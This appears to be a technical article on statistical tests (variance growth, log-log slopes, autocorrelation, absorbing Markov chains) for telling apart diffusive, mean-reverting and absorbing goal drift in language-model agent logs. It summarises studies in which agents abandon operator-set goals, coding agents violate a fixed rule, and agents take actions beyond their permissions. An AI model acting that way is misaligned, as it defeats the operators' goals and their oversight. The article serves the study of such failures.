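# Statistical tests for telling diffusive, mean-reverting and absorbing drift apart in agent logs

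## From an agent log to a drift series, and three models of drift

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a code editor or a trading interface. Its operators set the goal at the start, usually in a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else. Over a long run, the agent's behaviour can move away from that goal, which researchers call goal drift. At least three processes could cause it. The behaviour may wander with nothing to pull it back, wander while something keeps drawing it back to a typical level, or enter a state that it does not leave before the run ends. Average drift can rise over time in all three cases, so telling them apart takes statistical tests on the step-by-step logs of many runs.

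Here, a run is one complete execution of an agent on one task, and a step is one unit of time in the log, which can be an action, a tool call or a turn of conversation. The drift score $D_t$ is higher the further the agent's behaviour at step $t$ is from its goal.

### A trading agent and its log

Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, built a simulation that later studies of drift have reused. The agent manages the portfolio of a fictional hedge fund, and each step is one trading quarter. Its system prompt tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Fast-growing stocks have high emissions and slow-growing ones have low emissions, so no purchase serves both goals. The agent then receives news articles and investor emails arguing for the competing goal, but no order to change course. In a harder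 setting, it must first pursue the competing goal for 2 to 64 quarters as a means to its assigned goal, then notice that the fund has passed five billion dollars in assets and switch back.

An earlier version of the work, which has long appendices (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025, in *Technical Report*), reproduces the log of one quarter in full. The user message contains two news items, a complaint about environmental restrictions from the head of the options desk, growth forecasts for six stocks, and a colleague's question about a data pipeline. The agent, whose goal at this point is low emissions, writes out its reasoning and calls some of its eight tools. It checks the fund's assets, views the portfolio and splits a budget of 21.3 million dollars into four equal orders, two for low-emission stocks and two for oil companies. The simulator rejects the oil orders because neither stock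 is on sale that quarter. The agent answers the colleague and closes the quarter with half the money unspent. A quarter like this takes up very roughly 1,200 to 1,500 tokens (word fragments), and 64 of them take up about 91,000.

To turn such a log into a number, the researchers compute the share of the budget that went into stocks fitting the assigned goal,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t A_t}{\sum_t B_t},$$

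where $A_t$ is the agent's cumulative investment in those stocks and $B_t$ the budget available. They compute it once for the run under pressure ($r_e$) and once for a baseline run without pressure ($r_b$). The drift score is $r_b - r_e$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, with a maximum of 1. For the quarter just described, taken alone, $r_e$ is 0.5, and against a baseline that invests everything correctly the score would be 0.5. It would be the same if the oil purchases had gone through, or if the agent had simply saved the money. A second score covers inaction: the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that the agent ought to have sold, again relative to the baseline.

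Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 random seeds per condition. When the agents were under pressure and the prompt stated the goal plainly, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Describing the goal in the prompt as the agent's "one and only goal" lowered the scores significantly in every case. In the switching task, drift grew with the length of the detour. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted from the goal in 240 runs, but in the hardest condition it failed to sell what it should have, with an inaction score of 0.72.

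Their follow-up experiments give some evidence about which model of drift might apply. When they replaced the detour with a single token repeated to the same total length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the portfolio but emptied the agent's context (the text it can read), scores no longer rose with the length of the detour. When they replaced the agent's own past outputs with nonsense, scores rose with the number of nonsense examples. They conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier steps, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive. If the conclusion is right, one bad step makes the next more likely, and deviations should persist.

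A drift series depends on how the score is computed as well as on how the agent behaves. Arike and colleagues compute the score at each step $n$ as if the run had ended there, so each point includes all earlier steps. If an agent misinvests everything for five quarters and nothing afterwards, a score for each quarter alone drops to 0 at the sixth quarter. A running average of that score is still 0.5 at the tenth quarter and 0.17 at the thirtieth, which makes an immediate recovery look slow.

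Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, therefore replaced the cumulative score with one for the current state,

$$D_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{T_t},$$

where $S_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $M_t$ the money in stocks that do not, and $T_t$ the total. An agent that returns to its goal can now return to zero. The fix has a small cost: in quarters when the simulation offers no investments, they carry the last score forward, which puts flat stretches into the series that have nothing to do with the agent. The newer models they tested stayed near zero for 30 steps under pressure, and only GPT-4o mini drifted. Several of them did continue the drift when they took over a run that GPT-4o mini had already led astray. For statistical purposes a series stuck at zero is nearly useless, since all three models of drift can produce it, and the informative data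 come from weaker agents or harsher conditions.

### Other drift scores

Few tasks sort an agent's choices as neatly as a portfolio does. One alternative is to measure divergence from a reference model. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, let GPT-4.1 read the same conversation as the model under test and compare the probabilities that the two assign to possible outputs. Their score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

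$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

with $q_t$ for the tested model and $p_t$ for the reference. It is zero when the two distributions agree and has no upper limit. A high value means that the model behaves unlike GPT-4.1, which amounts to drift from the goal only as far as GPT-4.1 keeps to the goal itself. The same researchers therefore also had a judge, a separate language model, rate each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the user's goal.

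Judge models disagree with one another. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about videos, had three judge models score every run. Any two judges' scores for the same run differed by 0.10 to 0.11 on average and correlated at 0.83 to 0.86. This agreement is good for ranking agents but rather poor for tracking small changes in score from one step to the next.

A score that takes less compute uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. *SAHOO* (2026), a study of models that revise their own work, takes the cosine similarity $s$ between the first response and the response at time $t$ and defines drift as $(1-s)/2$. Identical embeddings score 0 and opposite ones score 1. Random high-dimensional vectors have a similarity near zero, so an unrelated text would score around 0.5, and scores well above that may be rare.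 The score also rises with any change of subject, including changes that the task requires.

The simplest score is a pass or a fail. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 requests in a row under one fixed rule, for example to leave user records unanonymised. They then searched the resulting code for a pattern that shows whether the agent obeyed, which they found more reliable than using a judge model. In one experiment, the violation rate of GPT-5 mini across ten runs reached 100 per cent by the ninth step. This average rate alone doesn't show whether each run switched once and stayed switched, or went back and forth while the chance of a violation rose at every step.

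A pass/fail label can make drift look absorbing because of how the label is defined. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) marks each action 1 if it exceeds the agent's permissions and 0 if not, and counts the run as drifting if the sum is above zero. If the run's label is updated after each step, it can go from 0 to 1 but never back, whatever the agent does next, so the tests should use the labels for single actions.

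### Three models of drift

Diffusive drift is a random walk:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + e_{t+1},$$

where $e_{t+1}$ is a random change with mean zero, independent of all earlier changes. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2026), in *Random walk*, show what follows from putting the equation into itself again and again: the present score is the sum of all past shocks, and no shock ever fades. Separate runs spread further and further apart. Adding a constant to each step gives the walk a steady slope. Statisticians call that constant the "drift", an unlucky clash of words; trend is the term for it here.

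Mean-reverting drift has a typical level $m$ and a persistence $\varphi$ between 0 and 1:

$$D_{t+1} = m + \varphi\,(D_t - m) + e_{t+1}.$$

Persistence, $\varphi$, is the share of a deviation that remains at the next step. With $\varphi = 0.5$, a deviation of 0.40 shrinks on average to 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.05. At $\varphi = 0$, past deviations have no effect on later values. Setting $\varphi = 1$ removes $m$ from the equation and leaves the random walk, which statisticians call the unit root case. A $\varphi$ above 1 would mean self-reinforcing drift, in which each deviation grows.

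In continuous time the mean-reverting model becomes the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists devised to describe how velocities relax in a gas:

$$dX_t = -\theta\,(X_t - \mu)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical level, $\theta$ the strength of the pull towards it, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $W_t$ a continuous random walk. *Mean Reversion and Heavy Tails* (Raubitzek, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2026) states that this process, observed at intervals of $\Delta t$, exactly follows the mean-reverting equation above, with $\varphi = e^{-\theta\Delta t}$. Persistence therefore depends on the interval between observations. If an agent's deviations keep 90 per cent of their size from one tool call to the next, they keep only 35 per cent over ten calls, so the same behaviour yields a $\varphi$ of 0.90 in a log measured in tool calls and 0.35 in one measured in quarters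 of ten calls each.

Absorbing drift needs states as well as scores. In a Markov chain the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, and a state $A$ is absorbing if its exit probability is zero:

$$P(S_{t+1} = A \mid S_t = A) = 1.$$

*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) gives the two conditions for an absorbing chain: at least one such state exists, and every other state can lead to one in a finite number of steps. If the transient states, those that the process can leave for good, come first, the table of transition probabilities takes the form

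$$P = \begin{bmatrix} Q & R \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix},$$

with $Q$ for moves among transient states, $R$ for moves into absorbing ones, and the zero and the identity matrix $I$ for the fact that nothing comes back. Absorption need not be bad. In *The 4/δ Bound* the absorbing state is a program that has passed verification, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits agent logs with two absorbing states, success and failure.

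*SafetyDrift* (2026) applies the absorbing model to drift. It sorts each step of 285 runs into five risk levels, from safe to violated. An agent at the safe level stayed there at the next step 54 per cent of the time and moved to mild risk 32 per cent of the time. From mild risk, 13 per cent of steps went straight to a violation. No run left the violated level, partly because the levels are based on data exposure and tool escalation that can only accumulate. An agent that had returned to proper conduct would therefore still count as having violated.

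The invented series below show the three models over ten steps. The random walk and the mean-reverting series have the same shocks, including a large one of +0.40 at step 3. The mean-reverting series has $m = 0.10$ and $\varphi = 0.5$. The absorbing series enters its final state at step 6.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
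| Mean-reverting | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Absorbing | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shock has disappeared from the mean-reverting series by step 8. It persists in the random walk, so anyone who saw only that row could easily mistake it for a series from an agent that changed state at step 3 and stayed there.

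### Attractors and absorbing states

An attractor is a region to which runs return after leaving it, whereas an absorbing state is one they never leave. The level $m$ is the centre of an attractor: noise moves the score away from $m$, and the pull brings it back. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) studies attractors of this kind in embedding space, for models that repeatedly rewrite their own output, and finds that the wording of the prompt determines whether the loop contracts or keeps exploring. An attractor need not lie near the goal. With $m = 0.8$, an agent keeps returning to the wrong behaviour, and a correction that does not change $m$ wears off.

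The two are hard to tell apart in a short run. An agent with a 2 per cent chance per step of leaving a bad state will still be there after 20 steps about two times in three, and in those runs its log will look exactly like absorption.

The three models lead to different forecasts. Suppose that testing stops at step 30 but the agent will run to step 300. Under a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 0.02, the typical distance from the start grows from 0.11 to 0.35. Under mean reversion with the same shocks and $\varphi = 0.5$, the typical distance from $m$ is 0.02 at both points, so the short test is a fair guide to the longer run. With a 1 per cent chance of absorption at each step, 26 per cent of runs have been absorbed by step 30 and 95 per cent by step 300. The risks also differ. A wandering agent's runs go wrong in different directions, which statisticians would describe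 as variance, while an agent that has settled on a wrong goal may pursue it competently for as long as the run lasts, which they would describe as bias.

### What agent data look like

Many of the standard tests for these models come from economics, where an analyst often has a single long series, while agent researchers have many short ones. The writing task used by Dongre and colleagues lasts 8 turns, the one used by Saebo and colleagues lasts 12 steps, and runs in *SafetyDrift* average about eight transitions. However, Cao and colleagues collected 25,207 runs, and a test that pools runs can partly make up for how short each one is.

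Most of the scores have a minimum and a maximum. Hamaker and Hoekstra point out that a bounded scale is incompatible with a true random walk, which must be able to rise or fall without limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, diffusive drift can hold only as an approximation away from the ends. Near the ends, the limits push the score back, much as mean reversion would. Scores also contain measurement noise, which moves the series up and down but does not affect the agent's later behaviour.

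Runs also differ in length. Some agents finish early, some fail, and some hit a limit on steps or cost before the event being studied occurs. Statisticians call this last case censoring. The runs that reach step 50 are not a random sample of those that began. Individual steps can also be missing. When a coding agent refuses a request, Saebo and colleagues record neither a pass nor a fail.

Finally, the runs of Cao and colleagues cover 648 tasks in seven domains, and some of those tasks surely cause more drift than others. If each task has its own typical level of drift, runs on different tasks will stay at different levels from beginning to end, and in pooled data those differences look like shocks that never fade.

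## How the spread between runs grows with step count

A simple way to compare the three models is to run the same agent on the same task many times and compute $V_t$, the variance of the drift score across runs at each step $t$. For the derivations, suppose every run starts at the same score and the score has no measurement noise.

### What each model predicts

In a random walk, the score at step $t$ is the starting score plus $t$ independent shocks. Variances of independent quantities add up, so with shocks of variance $\sigma^2$,

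$$V_t = \sigma^2 t.$$

Under mean reversion, each shock shrinks by the factor $\varphi$ at every later step. A shock from $k$ steps ago therefore adds only $\varphi^{2k}\sigma^2$ to the variance, and the sum is

$$V_t = \sigma^2\left(1 + \varphi^2 + \dots + \varphi^{2(t-1)}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-\varphi^{2t}}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

The term $\varphi^{2t}$ shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows, so the variance levels off at $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$. With $\varphi = 0.95$, this limit is $10.3\sigma^2$, and the variance reaches half of it by step 7 and 90 per cent by step 23.

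For absorbing drift, take the simplest case, in which the score is 0 until a run enters the absorbing state and $J$ from then on. If $F_t$ is the share of runs that have entered it by step $t$, the mean score is $JF_t$ and the mean squared score is $J^2F_t$, so

$$V_t = J^2F_t - (JF_t)^2 = J^2F_t(1-F_t).$$

The variance between runs is largest when half of them have entered the bad state. With a constant hazard $h$ per step, the probability that a run has entered by step $t$ is $F_t = 1-(1-h)^t$, so a hazard of 2 per cent puts the peak near step 34. The variance then falls because more and more runs are in the same bad state, so a shrinking spread is not evidence that agents are recovering.

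| Step | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (in units of $\sigma^2$) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Mean reversion, $\varphi = 0.95$ (in units of $\sigma^2$) | 1 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Absorption, 2% hazard (in units of $J^2$) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

By step 50, the random walk has nearly five times the variance of the mean-reverting process. The gap is much smaller in short runs. Over eight steps, the length of Dongre and colleagues' writing task, the variance grows 8-fold under the random walk, 6.5-fold under absorption and 5.7-fold under mean reversion. Arike and colleagues had 20 runs per condition. A variance estimated from 20 normally distributed scores has a standard error of about a third of its value, which is too large to tell these three figures apart.

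Absorption resembles diffusion early on because few runs have entered the absorbing state. $F_t$ is then close to $ht$ and $1-F_t$ is close to 1, so $V_t$ is close to $J^2ht$, which grows linearly with $t$. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 2 per cent chance per step of jumping from one end to the other gives almost the same early variance as a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.14.

The distribution of scores is more informative here than its variance. At step 10 of the absorbing process, 18 per cent of runs are at $J$ and the rest are at 0, while the random walk has one bell-shaped cluster that widens with each step. Histograms at a few steps would show the difference unless measurement noise blurs it. Two equally large clusters, each with standard deviation $s$, merge into a single hump if their centres are less than $2s$ apart.

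This check doesn't work on a pass/fail score, which always has two clusters. If a share $p$ of runs fail at a step, the variance at that step is $p(1-p)$, whatever process produced the failures. For GPT-5 mini's coding runs, the variance would therefore provide no information beyond the average violation rate.

Runs may also end up in different absorbing states. If $J$ varies from run to run and doesn't depend on when the run enters, the variance becomes

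$$V_t = F_t\,\mathrm{Var}(J) + F_t(1-F_t)\,\bar{J}^2,$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the average of $J$. Once every run has entered some state, the variance stays at $\mathrm{Var}(J)$, a plateau that looks like mean reversion even though nothing is pulling any run back.

### The log-log slope

Physicists have a similar problem when they film a particle moving inside a cell and want to know whether it diffuses freely. Their main tool, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Genuine and spurious (non-)ergodicity in single particle tracking*, describe it, is the mean squared displacement, which often follows a power law:

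$$\langle (D_t - D_0)^2 \rangle \propto t^{\alpha}.$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over runs. A power law is a straight line on log-log axes, and its slope is the displacement exponent $\alpha$. Ordinary diffusion has $\alpha = 1$. Subdiffusion ($\alpha < 1$) is common for particles in crowded cytoplasm, and superdiffusion ($\alpha > 1$) occurs when molecular motors drag cargo through a cell.

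If all runs start at the same score and their average does not change, the mean squared displacement equals the variance $V_t$. A trend of $c$ per step adds $c^2t^2$ to the mean squared displacement but does not affect the variance, so the variance is the safer choice for agents whose average score rises.

The random walk has a slope of 1 throughout. Mean reversion with $\varphi = 0.95$ gives a slope of 0.88 between steps 1 and 5 and 0.27 between steps 10 and 50. Absorption with a 2 per cent hazard gives 0.92 and, by coincidence, also 0.27. Fitting one line through steps 10 and 50 would therefore give the same "subdiffusive" exponent for an agent that keeps correcting itself and an agent that breaks down permanently. Wang and colleagues warn that different mechanisms can share an exponent, so identifying a process takes other statistics as well. In this example, a plot with more points would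 help, since the absorbing curve turns down after step 34.

The exponent also depends on what the score measures. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated it for the Pythia language models, over training checkpoints instead of agent steps. Late in training, the squared distance that the models' weights had moved grew with an exponent of 0.83 to 1.1, close to that of a random walk. For the probabilities that the same models assigned to a fixed set of texts, the exponent was only 0.15 to 0.33. They suggest that many different weight settings produce the same outputs, so the weights can keep moving while behaviour hardly changes. Similarly, a score based on the text of an agent's code might wander while a score based on what the code does hardly changes.

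### Averaging over runs and along one run

An analyst with one long run can average along it instead, over all pairs of steps that are $q$ steps apart:

$$\frac{1}{T-q}\sum_{t=1}^{T-q}(D_{t+q}-D_t)^2,$$

where $T$ is the length of the run. For an ordinary random walk this converges to the same value, $\sigma^2q$, as the average over runs, as *Single particle tracking in systems showing anomalous diffusion* (2010) shows for long records.

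For mean reversion, the average over runs and the average along one run can differ by a factor of two. If all runs start exactly at the typical level $m$, only the later score varies, and the average over runs levels off at $\sigma^2/(1-\varphi^2)$. Along one run both scores vary, so the average levels off at twice that. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of 200 runs that all started at zero. They suggest still averaging over runs, but measuring each displacement from a later step, once the effect of the starting score has faded. Researchers often define an agent's score so that a fresh agent starts near zero, and the resulting mismatch could easily look like a change in the agent's behaviour partway through the run.

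An average along the run is unaffected by anything that shifts the whole run up or down. The variance ratio, which compares changes over different numbers of steps, relies on the same property. But the pairs in the average overlap heavily. A 50-step run contains only ten pairs that are 40 steps apart, and any two of them share at least 31 steps.

A single jump also looks like diffusion in such an average. Suppose a 50-step run moves from 0 to $J$ halfway through and otherwise stays still. Of the $50-q$ pairs, $q$ straddle the jump (for $q$ up to 25), so the average is $J^2q/(50-q)$, which gives a log-log slope of 1.05 between $q=1$ and $q=5$. Comparing runs helps, because if each step has a 2 per cent chance of a jump, 36 per cent of 50-step runs contain no jump and have an average of zero. Wang and colleagues measure this variation with the ergodicity breaking parameter, which is the variance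 of the along-run averages between runs, divided by the square of their mean. It tends to zero for long random walks. In agent logs a large value would suggest rare jumps, although it could also come from tasks with shocks of different sizes.

### Other causes of the same curves

So far, every run has used the same task. If typical drift levels vary between tasks with variance $\tau^2$, pooling runs across tasks adds $\tau^2$ to the variance at every step. With $\tau^2 = 50\sigma^2$, a pure random walk has a pooled variance of $51\sigma^2$ at step 1 and $100\sigma^2$ at step 50. Its log-log slope between those steps is 0.17 instead of 1, which makes the growth hard to see. Computing the variance among runs of the same task and then averaging over tasks removes this effect, as does measuring each run from its own starting score.

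Tasks can also differ in how fast drift builds up. If task $k$ has a trend of $c_k$ per step, the pooled variance contains the term $\mathrm{Var}(c)\,t^2$, which has a slope of 2 and eventually outgrows the other terms. Before then, it can produce almost any slope. For example, suppose the runs are mean-reverting with $\varphi = 0.95$ and the trends differ between tasks with a standard deviation of $0.107\sigma$. The pooled variance rises from $7.7\sigma^2$ at step 10 to $38.6\sigma^2$ at step 50. Both the variance and the step count grow fivefold, so the slope is 1, as it would be for random walks, even though every run is mean-reverting. Computing the variance within each task also removes this term, as long as the trend is the same for all runs of a task.

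The spread between runs of a bounded score levels off even without mean reversion. A random walk confined between 0 and 1 ends up equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. An unbounded walk with steps of standard deviation 0.05 would reach that variance at about step 33, so the confined walk's variance must level off around then or somewhat later.

Occasional corrections also make the variance level off. Wang and colleagues analyse a random walk that returns to its starting point at random moments. If the chance of a return is $r$ per step, the variance levels off at about $\sigma^2/r$. For an agent that wanders freely but fully corrects its drift once every ten steps on average, for example by rereading its instructions, the variance would settle near $10\sigma^2$, almost exactly where it settles under constant mean reversion with $\varphi = 0.95$. The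 distributions still differ in shape. The resetting agent's distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, because some runs have just returned and others have wandered for a long time.

The spread can also change because some runs end before others. Suppose half of the runs are on easy tasks, with $\sigma^2 = 1$, and all finish at step 20, while the other half are on hard tasks, with $\sigma^2 = 3$, and continue. The variance jumps from 40 at step 20 to 63 at step 21, although no agent has changed its behaviour. If operators stop the runs that drift furthest, the spread instead appears to stabilise. Restricting the analysis to runs that last until the final step removes the jump, but the result then holds only for tasks that take that long.

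Measurement noise has led physicists to report anomalous diffusion where there was none, according to *Towards a robust criterion of anomalous diffusion* (2022). *Improved estimation of anomalous diffusion exponents in single particle tracking experiments* (2012) explains that noise with standard deviation $\rho$ affects both ends of a displacement, so it adds $2\rho^2$ to the squared displacement at every lag and always lowers the fitted exponent. If the noise is as large as one step of a random walk, the exponent fitted between lags 1 and 10 drops from 1 to 0.60. Physicists estimate $\rho$ by tracking a particle they know is stationary, then subtract $2\rho^2$.

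For agents, the closest equivalent is to have the judge model score the same log several times, which captures only the noise in the judging. An embedding model gives the same log the same score every time, but that score may still vary with incidental wording that doesn't affect what the agent does next.

### The Hot Mess of AI

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated runs of a language model disagree and how that disagreement relates to length. To find out whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being inconsistent, they split the error on each question into squared bias (the error of the average answer) and variance (the scatter around that average). Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

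The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about the model's own attitudes to AI safety, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that an agent solves by taking actions in a command-line environment. Across groups of questions sorted by average length, error-incoherence rose with length on all of these tasks. On the science questions, bias and variance both grew, but variance grew faster.

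The horizontal axis shows the average length of finished runs, and each group contains different questions, so this does not establish that $V_t$ grows with $t$, which would favour diffusive drift. The questions with longer answers were also harder, with lower accuracy. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers fitted log-log lines to the variance of the answers' text embeddings against reasoning length. Each point is again a different question, so the slope may reflect only which questions call for long reasoning, even though it looks like a displacement exponent.

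In the software results, if the agent's code passes a unit test in a share $p$ of runs, the error for that test is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The test's error-incoherence is therefore $p$, which is zero for a test that fails every time. If all tasks had the same hazard of one permanent failure, longer runs would have lower error-incoherence, because more of them would have failed in the same way. Hägele and colleagues found that longer runs had higher error-incoherence. This is only mild evidence against that version of absorbing drift, because the long and short runs were on different tasks.

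To address the objection about difficulty, the researchers took the samples for each science question and software task and split them at their median length, with about 15 on each side. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. This comparison removes differences between questions and is the paper's best evidence that length itself is connected with spread.

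Comparing the two halves still doesn't measure growth within a run, because each run is scored only at the end and the halves contain different runs. A run may well be long because it went astray early and needed extra steps. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also suggests that on many questions a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify fewer of the answer options than a long one can. Longer samples would then scatter more because of the questions, regardless of what the model was doing.

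Members of the research team replied to criticism under another post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. One called the relation between length and error-incoherence "extremely robust". Another conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The same researcher distinguished this from correlation between errors within a single transcript, which the team had not studied. Persistence $\varphi$ describes that correlation, so the paper's main experiments provide little evidence about the central difference between the three models.

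Hägele and colleagues followed the spread step by step in one experiment. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that walks downhill to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose with step count for every model size. It levelled off sooner in the smaller models, when they lost the correct path and got stuck, which reduced their variance. This plateau did not come from a pull towards the goal. The models ran without random sampling, so all of the variation came from the starting points. Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while variance falls, provided that bias falls faster.

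In their discussion, the researchers write that variance "typically accumulates over a trajectory unless there is an active correction mechanism". This is roughly the distinction between a random walk and mean reversion, but they offer it as motivation and say that they did not investigate mechanisms. The software tasks would be a good place to do so, because running the unit tests after every action, instead of once at the end, would give a curve of $V_t$ from each task's 30 runs.

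### Models that rewrite their own output

Experiments in which a model repeatedly processes its own text do record every step. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and one starting sentence, about music connecting people across cultures. In one loop, the model rewrote the sentence 50 times, making it slightly more fluent each time. Similarity between consecutive versions ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original settled near 0.75. In the other, the model summarised the sentence and negated its main idea each time. Similarity between consecutive versions swung mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2.

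The paper classifies the first loop as contractive and the second as exploratory, with unbounded divergence, but similarity to the original levels off in both. A loop that wandered without limit would also produce a flat line, because similarity can hardly fall further once two sentences have nothing in common. Stronger evidence for an attractor in the first loop is that successive versions remain close together and a clustering algorithm finds stable groups. At a medium setting it finds two groups, covering iterations 0 to 18 and 21 to 50, which would also fit a process that changed state once and stayed there. At a coarser setting it finds only one. Each loop was run only once, so variance across runs can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

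In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had several models rephrase 450 starting sentences, again for 50 rounds. When the model always chose its most probable next token, the chains usually settled into a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Each round depended only on the previous sentence, so once a deterministic model repeats a sentence, it must repeat the same cycle forever, and that cycle is a true absorbing set. With random sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. Absorption is less clear for an agent because its log keeps growing, so it never receives exactly the same input twice.

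The starting sentence also mattered. With GPT-4o mini and random sampling, the correlation between its length and the number of distinct versions was 0.64 for sentences from one collection of books but 0.23 for sentences from film scripts, a small-scale example of task heterogeneity. The result also depended on the unit of text, since single sentences often recurred word for word even though the whole paragraphs containing them rarely did.

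Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how two nearly identical runs separate. They made tiny changes to the numerical representation of a prompt and ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model without random sampling. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states stayed small or shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance jumped and soon levelled off, because the space of internal states is bounded. The distance between sentence embeddings of the same output rose more gradually.

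The smoother curve looks more like diffusion only because a sentence embedding averages over many tokens. Averaging over pairs has a similar effect. If every pair jumps to a distance $J$ at its own moment, the mean distance at step $t$ is $JF_t$, where $F_t$ is the fraction of pairs that have jumped by then. This curve is smooth and shows no jumps. Plots of individual pairs would show them if the score is fine-grained enough to register them.

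## Autocorrelation and the regression of change on level

The variance between runs depends on persistence only indirectly. Autocorrelation is a more direct measure: it is the correlation between the score at one step and the score $k$ steps later, where $k$ is the lag. An analyst with many runs of one task can pick two steps and correlate the scores across runs. For a single run, the usual estimate at lag 1, which Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015) compare with several others in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, is

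$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(D_t-\bar D)(D_{t+1}-\bar D)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(D_t-\bar D)^2},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average score of the run.

### The pattern under each model

Once the effect of the starting score has faded, a mean-reverting process has an autocorrelation of $\varphi^k$ at lag $k$, which halves every $\ln 0.5/\ln\varphi$ steps. This half-life is 1 step at $\varphi = 0.5$, 6.6 steps at 0.9 and 13.5 steps at 0.95.

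The autocorrelation of a random walk at a given lag changes over time. If all runs start at the same score, the correlation across runs between the scores at steps $t$ and $t+k$ is $\sqrt{t/(t+k)}$. For fixed $k$, this rises towards 1 as $t$ grows, because the shocks that the two scores share make up a growing fraction of the later score.

For absorbing drift, take the earlier case of a score that is 0 before absorption and $J$ afterwards. If $F_s$ and $F_t$ are the shares of runs absorbed by an earlier step $s$ and a later step $t$, the correlation is

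$$\sqrt{\frac{F_s(1-F_t)}{F_t(1-F_s)}}.$$

The table compares scores ten steps apart.

| Steps | Random walk | Mean reversion, $\varphi = 0.95$ | Absorption, 2% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 50 and 60 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 100 and 110 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The autocorrelation and the regression slope identify mean reversion in long runs, but they are similar for a random walk and absorption at all run lengths. The individual changes separate those two better, because a random walk keeps moving at every step while an absorbed run stops.

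When autocorrelation is estimated within a single run, subtracting the run's own average forces the estimates at lags 1 to $T-1$ to sum to exactly $-1/2$, whatever process produced the scores. Even a pure random walk therefore shows negative autocorrelation at some lags, which is easy to misread as mean reversion.

### Regressing the change on the level

A second way to estimate persistence is to ask whether high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise. Subtracting $D_t$ from both sides of the mean-reverting equation gives

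$$\Delta D_t = D_{t+1} - D_t = (1-\varphi)m + (\varphi-1)D_t + e_{t+1}.$$

This is the straight line $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$ plus noise, where the slope $b$ is $\varphi - 1$. The average change is zero at $D_t = -a/b = m$, so the regression also estimates the resting level. With $m = 0.10$ and $\varphi = 0.5$, for example, $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is $-0.5$.

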